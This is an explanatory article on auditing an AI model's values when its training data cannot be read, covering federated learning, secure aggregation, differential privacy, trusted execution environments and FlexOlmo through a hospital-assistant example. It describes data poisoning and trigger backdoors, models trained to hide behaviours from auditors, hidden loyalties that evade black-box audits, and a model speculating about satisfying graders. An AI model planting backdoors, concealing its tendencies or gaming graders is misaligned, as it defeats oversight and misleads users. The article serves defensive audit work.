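# Auditing a Model's Values When Its Training Data Cannot Be Inspected

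## What data inspection contributes to an audit of a model's values

A values audit investigates whether an AI model has tendencies its developer did not intend, such as flattering users, favouring one company's products or concealing its own mistakes. Part of that work normally happens before the model exists, through data inspection, in which people read, search or filter the training examples, or use software whose findings they can see. Some developers cannot do this because privacy rules, hardware or a contract prevents them from seeing the text. Anyone auditing their models needs to know what inspection would have provided before looking for a replacement.

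Suppose five hospitals want a shared assistant for their doctors that drafts discharge letters, answers questions about drugs and summarises patient histories. A developer supplies a general-purpose language model and coordinates the training. In each round, the developer sends the current model to all five hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own notes and returns only the changes to the model, which the developer averages into the next version. Nobody at the developer may read any patient text. This is federated learning, which *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition of: raw data stays with each participant and only updates are sent. A developer would be equally unable to read the data if training ran inside a trusted execution environment (hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read), or on a licensed private corpus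 whose owner permits training but restricts reading.

The case is invented but close to existing work. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted language models with clinical notes from several institutions without pooling the notes. They tested the models on five patient cohorts, where the task was to pick out problems, treatments, tests and drugs. On one cohort, the jointly trained model scored 0.850 on strict F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, and a model trained on pooled notes scored 0.856. With so little accuracy to gain from pooling, hospitals have little reason to give up their records. The study measured accuracy, cost and privacy, but did not measure what the models had come to favour or advise.

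### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

The hospitals are fine-tuning, which means further training a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, the numbers that make up the model, and the model Li and colleagues used has eight billion of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids sending all of these back and forth. It freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, together called an adapter, whose product is added to W, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. By sending only adapters, Li and colleagues cut communication by 98.5%.

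Small adapters can still cause large changes in behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, note that earlier researchers had produced broadly harmful models with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. The format is convenient for an auditor because everything the hospitals' notes did to the model is contained in the adapter. Removing it restores the starting model, the checkpoint from before training on the hidden data.

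### What a values audit looks for

In an audit, a model's values are its stable tendencies in what it favours, refuses, advises or conceals across situations, with no implication that it has feelings or beliefs. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) use a similar concept, the "persona", which they define as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They measure it by asking the model many questions from one domain and calculating the share of answers that show the pattern. An assistant that once recommends surgery too early has made an error, but if it leans towards surgery across hundreds of varied questions about backs, knees and shoulders, that tendency is a measurable value.

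Researchers usually call the search for such tendencies alignment auditing. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AuditBench* as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, and they built 56 models with such behaviours for auditors to practise on. Some of the behaviours, like flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary replies, while others, like loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when the conversation reaches a relevant subject. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked, so auditors can learn little by asking directly.

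For the hospital assistant, the audit would ask whether it prefers one manufacturer's drugs, whether it discourages second opinions, whether its advice changes with a patient's insurance, and whether it hides uncertainty from the doctor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its commercial model Claude Opus 4.8 covers a longer list of concerns: hidden goals, cooperation with misuse, sycophancy, manipulation and attempts to undermine safeguards. The evidence came from automated conversations, studies of the model's internals, reports from pilot users and a "training data review". For that review, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's own behaviour during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the reviewers found the model speculating about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. This is useful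 evidence, but despite the review's name, sampling these transcripts is different from reading the examples that went into the model.

### Where unwanted values come from

A contributor, meaning any person, device or organisation whose data helps train the model, may be hostile. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Suppose somebody at one hospital plants examples among the notes that teach the assistant to add a gardening tip whenever a doctor's question contains the word "marigold", and to behave normally otherwise. The learned habit is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, and "marigold" is its trigger. Poisoning need not involve a trigger, since a contributor could also try to shift the model's advice everywhere. Poisoning gives auditors a clear reason to read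 the data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments in which software that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples, while questioning the finished models mostly failed to reveal the behaviour.

Far more often, one would expect, the contributor is honest and the data is contaminated. A hospital's archive may contain a discredited pain protocol, or letters built on a template that a drug company supplied. Nobody meant to teach the assistant anything with these. The damage may also spread beyond medicine. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, the models also gave unsafe advice about cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity, at rates that tracked the medical rate closely. Writing p for the share of unsafe answers and Φ⁻¹ for the probit transform (the inverse of the normal distribution's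 cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100%), they found

Φ⁻¹(p elsewhere) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p in medicine),

with roughly the same intercept α and slope β across models for a given pair of domains. For home repairs the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning barely moved the slope in the model they examined for this, so the hospitals' choice of adapters would probably not contain the spread.

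Contaminated training data is a reason to check whether a fault has spread, but a weak basis for assuming that it has. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow bad dataset. Only two showed it consistently across repeated runs, and it tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task. In their medical experiments, stopping training early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Mukherjee and colleagues also used training answers written to show the fault, whereas in a hospital archive only a minority of notes would contain it.

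Data in which nothing is wrong is the hardest source to deal with. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, generated thousands of small datasets that read like ordinary training material but changed a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. One consists of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. These datasets are synthetic, and many of the effects are modest. Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial case, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out, after release, to have increased dishonesty. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmful answers after one pass of fine-tuning on Dolly, a standard public dataset of benign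 instructions and responses. In the hospital example, accurate, well-written discharge letters that never mention doubt might teach the assistant never to mention it either.

### Removing, predicting and tracing

Data inspection does three jobs for an auditor, and they are not equally useful against a saboteur, a bad archive and a clean-looking dataset.

Before training, people or classifiers go through the examples and remove those that are false, unsafe or out of place. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among the methods it used to clean the data for Opus 4.8. Removal works well for the discredited pain protocol, and for poisoning when the planted examples look odd. It helps little when each example is acceptable on its own, because the reviewer finds nothing to delete.

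Prediction also happens before training, but it means forecasting what a model will be like after learning from the whole dataset. People find this difficult. Machine-learning researchers who read the datasets of Ye and colleagues named a real side effect in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, compute a forecast instead. They run the data through the starting model before any training on it, average the model's internal activations over all the examples, and add a scaled copy of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. If the answers shift, training on the data may shift them too. In one test, the data had a hidden tendency to make the model name the panda as its favourite animal, although screeners had removed anything that pointed to pandas. Training raised the panda's share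 of answers from 13.4% to 30%, and the method had forecast 25.8%. Keyword search and a language model reading the text had found nothing. Other forecasts were much worse. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the method forecast 22%, but the share after training was 98.4%. For New York, it forecast a rise, but the share collapsed. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of scaling factors, and nobody could know in advance which factor would give it. The method can currently suggest where to look, but it cannot show that a dataset is safe.

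Tracing starts with an unwelcome behavior and looks for the training examples responsible. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this and applies it to Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data. The tool describes every training question and answer by a list of features. Given a faulty reply, it identifies the feature that makes the reply faulty, retrieves the 1,000 training answers most like it, and counts which features recur in the questions paired with those answers. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in response to questions that were merely phrased formally. The tool traced this to coding datasets full of ornate wording. For example, "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those occurrences come from one coding dataset.

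In another case, Murray and colleagues used tracing to reduce a fault. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had trained it to correct false claims about inventors, and it had learned to reject true claims phrased the same way. In retraining experiments, removing those examples reduced the fault, as did adding others in which the model accepted a true claim. The corrections were all accurate, so a reviewer checking them for errors would have passed them.

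A more mathematical form of tracing estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. For a behaviour φ and a training example z, Paulo and colleagues approximate the influence

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss on that example, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. Put roughly, the score is high when a training step on the example would move the weights in the direction that produces more of the behaviour. They tested the scores by retraining. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed that, removing the most influential fifth brought it down to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Deleting the fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated worst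 made no significant difference. How bad an example looks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much harm it does, even when every example in the set is bad.

All of these methods run on the text itself or on gradients and activations computed from it. If the hospital assistant starts recommending one brand of anticoagulant, the developer can observe and measure the habit but cannot search the notes for its cause.

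### What an auditor may have access to

The auditor's remaining options depend on their access. Five kinds matter in the hospital case, and having one does not guarantee having the next.

| Access | What the auditor can work with | Who has it in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Questions and the model's answers | A regulator or customer with a login |
| Weights (white-box) | The model's numbers and its internal activations | The developer, and anyone it admits |
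| Starting model | The checkpoint from before the hospitals' training | The developer, which supplied it |
| Individual updates | Each hospital's changes, round by round | The developer, unless secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only the sum) conceals them |
| Permission to run code near the data | Results of approved programs, without the text | Whoever the hospitals allow |

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each word. Published schemes disagree about where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access and treats the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator. The hospitals' developer does not fit this scheme, because it owns the weights but has never seen the data. *Frontier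 AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with source code and logs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also separate access to the model from information about it. This separation works better when the training data is hidden. However, the highest of the three access levels they propose combines white-box access with comprehensive information, which can include information about training data. The hospitals' developer could tell an outside auditor little about that data, however willing it was.

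More access does not help every audit equally. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internals. More queries and larger auditors mattered more than deeper access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. Lie detection improved mainly with the first step into the model's hidden layers. Values audits resemble the last two tasks more than the first, which is a reason to seek the weights. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with both the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because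 the successful team had both, the result does not show how far it would have got with only the weights, as in the case of the hospitals' developer.

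## Recording what each training arrangement hides and what it still shows

An audit of the hospital assistant should begin with an inventory. For each stage of training, the auditor records where the raw text was, who could read it, what left that place and in what form, and who could run a program on it. "We cannot inspect the data" is too vague an entry, because the notes may never have left the hospitals, may have left encrypted, or may sit on the developer's own disks under a contract that forbids anyone to open them. The auditor can get different evidence in each case, and some of it will be lost unless somebody arranges to keep it before training starts.

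Often the developer can read the data for every stage of training but one. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes small language models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, that learn first from synthetic text and then from what people type. Staff can inspect the synthetic text before using it. Pre-training on it gave a 22.8% relative improvement in next-word accuracy over pre-training on web pages, but later training on users' typing still improved the models significantly. An auditor of such a keyboard can read the first stage's data and should concentrate on the second stage. The hospital assistant is similar because the developer can see all of its training data except the fine-tuning data.

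### Federated learning

The usual method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for phones. In round t, each selected contributor k trains the current model, wₜ, on its own nₖ examples, often in several passes, and sends back its version of the weights, wₖ, or the difference from wₜ, which carries the same information. The server then takes an average weighted by the amount of data:

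wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where n is the number of examples that the round's contributors hold between them. A hospital with 50,000 of the 100,000 notes therefore supplies half of every average. If the discredited pain protocol is in that hospital's archive, it will pull the shared model further than the same protocol would from a small clinic. In this basic version the server needs the counts to do the weighting, so the auditor can ask for them.

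Averaging works because every hospital starts a round from the same checkpoint. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small networks that recognised handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights and trained on different data, it did better on the full training set than either network. The shared checkpoint also lets the auditor compare the hospitals' updates directly, because each is a change to the same known model.

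A single update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues note that in some simple language models, the non-zero entries in one person's update show exactly which words that person typed. Updates from larger networks reveal less, although attacks on them are still possible. Such a leak could help an auditor find the hospital that taught the assistant about marigolds, but it would also threaten the privacy of the hospital's patients. Privacy engineers have spent a decade working to close these leaks, and each time they succeed, auditors lose evidence.

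The updates may also have been deleted before an audit begins. McMahan and colleagues recommend treating them as temporary, since the server no longer needs an update after applying it. The inventory should record whether the developer kept the hospitals' updates, or at least the averaged model after each round. With only the final model, an auditor cannot tell whether an unwanted behavior appeared gradually or in a single round.

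### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average, and secure aggregation hides everything else about them from the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which every pair of contributors agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

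Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, −1 and 3. (A real update has millions of numbers, and the hospitals would mask each one in the same way.) A and B share the mask 10, A and C share −5, and B and C share 7. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
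| A | 4 | +10 − 5 | 9 |
| B | −1 | −10 + 7 | −4 |
| C | 3 | +5 − 7 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 9, −4 and 1, which tell it nothing about the individual updates except that they add up to 6.

Now suppose that B's update had been 20 instead, perhaps because somebody had tampered with its notes. With the same masks, the server would receive 9, 17 and 1. The sum would jump to 27, and a developer used to sums of around 6 would notice. But the masked numbers would not show that B was responsible, because which hospital sends the largest number depends on the masks. Had the three masks been 25, −6 and 3, hospital A would have sent 23, B would have sent −2 and C would have sent 6. The sum would still be 27, but B's number would be the smallest. Hospitals draw new masks each round, so comparing masked numbers between rounds would not identify B either.

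The full protocol does the arithmetic modulo a large number, which makes each masked value look uniformly random. It must also handle phones that go offline partway through, because their masks no longer cancel. Contributors therefore split the secrets used to generate their masks into shares and distribute them beforehand, so the server can rebuild a missing contributor's masks if enough of the others respond. A second mask protects a contributor whose message arrived late. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to tolerate the loss of up to a third of participants. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers each, it transmits 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unmasked.

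The hospitals can send their example counts through the same process. The server then learns the total number of notes but not how many each hospital contributed, so the auditor loses the weights in the averaging formula as well as the updates. The protocol also does not check whether an update was computed honestly. Bonawitz and colleagues focus on what a curious or dishonest server could learn and assume that users follow the protocol, so protecting against hostile updates requires a separate defence.

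The developer still has the model from before and after each round, and it knows which hospitals took part. If the assistant's advice on surgery changes in round 40, an auditor with the saved checkpoints can find the round and list the participants. Each hospital can also disclose its own update if it kept a copy. If only five hospitals took part, four of them could pool their updates and subtract them from the sum to obtain the fifth. Secure aggregation therefore hides much less in a small consortium whose members are willing to cooperate than among thousands of phones.

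### Differential privacy

Even if nobody sees a single update, the sum or the finished model may give something away about a person in the data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. The idea goes back to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one unit of data, such as one phone's or one patient's. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

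Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In training, M is the whole training run and its output is the model. A small ε means the same model would have been almost as likely without that person's data, and δ is a small extra allowance, often far below one in a million. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each unit can contribute, then adding random noise in proportion to the cap.

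The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends heavily on ε. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a Gboard system that finds popular words missing from the keyboard's dictionary, with ε = ln 3 per device per week. Here e^ε is 3, so a result with a 10% chance without your phone's data has at most a 30% chance with it, leaving δ aside. An earlier method had ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads, which lets a probability rise by a factor of up to about 22,000. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review of federated learning gives ε values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models. Those guarantees also assume that Google's server added the noise as claimed, which outsiders could not check at the time.

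An auditor should record the unit of protection next to ε. Suppose the hospitals choose ε = 1 for each note. The exponent grows with the number of notes that change together, so the factor is e¹⁰ for ten notes, and the guarantee has no practical meaning for a hospital's entire archive. A note-level guarantee therefore does little to limit how much one hospital can influence the assistant. The method is also designed to preserve widespread patterns. If thousands of letters follow a drug company's template, the model can still learn the template, and a count of those letters would still stand out from the noise, although the noise would probably hide a single planted note.

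### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, contributors encrypt the data itself and upload it to a server, where a program decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware keeps the program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This protects the contents even if someone compromises the operating system. An administrator can switch the machine off but should not be able to change what the program does.

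The hospitals also need to know which program will receive their notes, so they rely on attestation. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the first software to load. That software computes the hash of the next layer before starting it, and so on up to the training program. The resulting record carries a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, call this record the evidence. A contributor's device compares it with reference values, which define the software the device will trust, and with endorsements, such as signatures from people who vouch for a particular hash. The operator publishes the readable source code and build instructions so that anyone can compile the code and check whether the hash matches.

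Google has built a training system on these principles, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes the training program and puts it in an access policy, together with the hashes of the software that will run it. The policy goes into a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the key service's software and the access policy both appear in the public log.
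3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. When training begins, the key service checks the attestation of the machine that asks for the data. It releases the decryption keys only if the machine is running software that the policy allows.
5. That machine runs the program and may hand work to other TEEs after checking their attestations. Model checkpoints leave in readable form only where the program releases them, after the differential privacy step.

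In Google's older system, phones computed updates and sent them to the server. Here the server computes the updates inside the TEEs, so nobody can examine an individual update. Google's staff can see which uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents, and they receive the released checkpoints. An outside auditor can read the program in the public log, including how it adds noise.

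Operators may load parameters and proprietary code while the program is running, including code that transforms each user's data separately, and the log does not make these additions public. An auditor can confirm from the published program that these additions cannot break the privacy guarantee, but code that rewrites or drops part of each person's text could still change what the model learns. The auditor would have to ask the operator for that code, and for the starting model if the operator loaded it in the same way.

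With a system like Google's, the auditor also has to choose the checks before the first upload. A device fixes the permitted programs when it uploads its data, so a check devised later cannot run on those uploads unless the policy already allows it. Even an approved program cannot decrypt the data once the keys expire, which happens after 30 days in an example from Daly and colleagues. Notes that stay in a hospital's own archive, by contrast, remain available for later checks.

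The word "federated" in a model's documentation no longer shows where the data went. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition of federated learning, based on whether contributors control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise it. Encrypted uploads to a central server can meet that definition but not the older one, which requires raw data to stay with its contributors.

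### Where confidential training stands in 2026

Google introduced the technique for analytics before using it for training. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage reported finding 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, and they expected to start training models soon. By October 2025, Google was also running a language model inside TEEs. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how a four-billion-parameter model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. This is inference, the use of a finished model, so the transcripts do not change its weights.

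The new training system reached production in 2026, for Gboard. Daly and colleagues report that a Japanese keyboard model learned from 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days. Under the older system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days had contributed, and phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected. An auditor should record such figures because they show whose language shaped the model. For an English model, the new system cut training from two months to three weeks and used a third of the privacy budget. Typing speed and correction rates did not change in a live test.

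These models are small. The largest that Google has trained in this system has 10 million parameters, compared with eight billion in the model that Li and colleagues adapted for clinical notes. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the protected environment. Tandon (2026) reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production analysis of text with language models also runs entirely on ordinary processors, and names speed and memory as the obstacles to using models above 20 billion parameters.

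The hardware is also available to rent outside these systems. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced general availability of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a service in which several organisations can train a model on data that they do not reveal to one another or to Google. Support for newer Blackwell GPUs on a related service was still in preview. Customers can have Intel check the attestation instead of relying on Google. This is a vendor's announcement and gives no training results, but the five hospitals could plausibly use the service to fine-tune a large model on pooled, encrypted notes. To let outsiders verify the process, they would have to write and publish their own equivalent of Google's access policy.

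All of this depends on the hardware. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's manufacturer and the service's operator do not collude, and Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the machine from their threat model. A more common worry is side channels, which are indirect clues, such as timing or memory access patterns, from which an attacker may work out what a protected program is doing. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new ones. Their analytics system adds secure aggregation so that individual data stays encrypted even inside the TEE. This gives patients a second layer of protection, but it also prevents any program on the server from examining one contributor's data.

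Attestation shows an auditor which code ran, but not whether the hospitals' notes were accurate or whether anyone had planted anything in them, unless the attested program was written to test the data. The auditor relies on the hardware's integrity as much as on its secrecy. If an attacker could alter a running program without changing the attestation, the published source code would no longer be evidence of how the model learned.

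### Licensed private corpora

Suppose a medical publisher licenses its archive of case reports to train the assistant, on condition that no employee of the developer opens the files. The developer may store the archive on its own servers behind access controls, the publisher may run the developer's training code on its machines, or both may agree to use a trusted execution environment (TEE). The auditor should read the contract as carefully as the technical documentation. A contract that only bans people from reading the text may still allow a classifier to count dosage errors, while one that licenses the text only for training may not. The parties can also amend the contract during an audit, which they could not do with an expired encryption key.

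In a second version, the owner does the training and hands over only weights. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, shows how this can work with many owners. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, began with a public model of seven billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. Every data owner receives a copy. The model's layers contain feedforward networks, which process each token separately. The owner adds a second set of these networks, called an expert, which starts as a copy of the first. The owner then trains the new expert on private data while keeping the original model frozen. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another.

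Merging puts all the experts into a single model. A component called the router decides which of them should process each token. For an input x, a layer computes

y = Σᵢ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) Mᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ is owner i's expert, r(x)ᵢ is the router's score for it, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the sum covers only the experts with the highest scores. The scores come from a matrix with one row per expert. Each owner trains its own row along with its expert, so whoever merges the model can stack the rows without training on anybody's data. A short additional round of router training on public text improves the result but is optional.

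The full FlexOlmo model has eight experts, one public and seven each trained on 50 billion tokens from a separate dataset: news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics or Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for any given token. Its average score across 31 tasks was 52.4, about 24% higher than the public model's 42.4. (The paper's abstract gives 41%, which does not match these averages.) The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. In a smaller experiment with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. Models trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with about twice as much. Owners who keep their data separate therefore lose some performance, but not much. However, the datasets only stood in for closed ones, and the researchers could read them all.

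An owner can also withdraw its data from the model without retraining, by removing its expert and the matching row of the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Removal is cleanest if nobody has used the optional router training, because that step adjusts all the rows together while the expert is still present.

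FlexOlmo makes it unusually easy to trace a fault to the data owner whose contribution caused it, because whoever merges the model holds each owner's contribution separately. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this. An auditor could remove the publisher's expert and check whether the assistant still recommends surgery too often. Testing each expert alone would not be enough. Shi and colleagues found that combined experts improved on some tasks where no single expert had helped, so an unwanted tendency might also emerge only from a combination.

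An auditor who has the weights still lacks most of the training text. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and tried ten times to make them complete each one. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on that dataset alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo, while a model not trained on the dataset produced 0.1% by chance. The auditor also has to trust the owner's account of the training, because a finished expert contains no proof of which data or code produced it. Owners could provide some proof by training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

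### What "impossible to inspect" means

In all of these arrangements, a person or program can still process the raw text. The hospitals can read their own notes, the publisher can read its archive, and approved programs run on Gboard users' typing although, as Van Overveldt and Ramage put it, "no human can access data from individual devices". In the Recorder system, a language model processes every transcript it receives, and Google's analysts even learn roughly how common each topic is. A developer that calls its data impossible to inspect usually means that its own staff cannot read it. An auditor can often still ask the data's owner to examine it, or get permission to run a program that reports a total.

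Sometimes the data cannot be checked, for example because the keys have expired, a phone has deleted its records, or an owner refuses to run any code but its own. The inventory should list these cases separately from those where a check is possible but forbidden, or where nobody has asked for one.

The table shows the usual access under each arrangement. A particular contract or access policy may be stricter or looser, and an outside auditor gets whatever access the parties named here agree to give.

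| Arrangement | Who can see raw data | Who can see single updates | Who can see the starting model | Who can see the final weights | Who can run code near the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Each contributor, its own only | The developer, and the contributor that sent the update | The developer and the contributors | The developer and the contributors | Each contributor; the developer, with programs the contributor accepts |
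| Federated averaging with secure aggregation | Each contributor, its own only | Only the contributor that made the update | The developer and the contributors | The developer and the contributors | Each contributor; the developer, with programs the contributor accepts |
| Training in a TEE, as in Google's system | Each contributor, its own only | Nobody, since they exist only inside the TEE | The operator that loads it | The operator, once the program releases them | The operator, but only with programs in the access policy |
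| Licence to train without reading | The owner | The developer, as the difference between the final and starting weights | The developer | The developer | The owner; the developer, as far as the contract allows |
| Training by the owner, as in FlexOlmo | Each owner, its own only | Whoever merges the experts, and the owner of each | Everyone, since it is public | Whoever merges the experts | The owner |

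## Estimating what reading the data would have caught

If the five hospitals opened their archives, the developer would find some of the faults in the notes and miss others. Only the faults it would have found count as a cost of secrecy. For any one fault, the loss is

loss = P(found with the data) − P(found without it),

where P stands for probability. An auditor who assumes that inspection finds everything will overestimate the loss, and one who has a careless skim in mind will underestimate it. The first term should therefore describe inspection done well.

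The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training. Others work during training, by selecting reliable examples or weakening the effect of poisoned ones. The rest examine the finished model, using its weights and a small set of clean examples. The hospitals' developer cannot run the first kind itself but can run the last, although it would have to take its clean examples from public medical text.

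### Faults that inspection finds easily

Software can find conspicuous strings, such as garbled text or leftover formatting, without understanding medicine. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, prepared about 70,000 example conversations for an auditing exercise and failed to remove a formatting tag from 44 of them. A search for the tag finds all 44. Exact duplicates are just as easy to find. If one letter appears 4,000 times in a hospital's archive, the model will train on it 4,000 times, but a program that compares hashes will find every copy. Finding mislabelled material takes a little reading, because a folder called "discharge letters" may hold a supplier's brochures.

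Classifiers are good at recognising openly harmful text. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and scored every example with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers. Its AUC was 0.9998, meaning a randomly chosen piece of bad advice got a higher harm score than a randomly chosen piece of good advice 99.98% of the time. But those examples were bad by design, and bad examples in a real archive would be subtler and much rarer. Suppose that 100 of the hospitals' 100,000 notes recommend the discredited pain protocol, and that a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then receive about 1,100 notes, fewer than one in ten of them bad. At a minute per note, one person could read them all in under three working days.

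### The arithmetic of reading at random

A saboteur who plants only a few examples is harder to catch by reading. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on data poisoning. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to this text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models in each configuration, for a total of 72.

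With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked reliably at every model size tested, but with 100 it never did. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The attack's success in this experiment depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents, and adding clean text did not dilute the effect. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large datasets safer. However, the backdoor was simple and low-stakes. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safeguards, and leaves open whether the pattern continues in models above 13 billion parameters.

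Gibberish is easy for software to notice, so an automated filter might well have removed all 250 documents. A person reading a random sample would probably never have met one. If a corpus has N documents, of which k are planted, and someone reads n at random, the chance of reading at least one planted document is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

If 250 of 100 million documents are planted and the sample is 100,000, n/N is 0.001 and P is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. Reading that sample at a minute per document would take one person nearly 1,700 hours. Raising P to 95% would take a sample of about 1.2 million documents, or ten years of full-time work. These figures assume that the reader recognises every planted document on sight. If the reader recognises only half of them, the chance of catching one in the original sample falls to about 12%. In a web corpus full of broken pages, a reader may not recognise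 one page of gibberish as sabotage.

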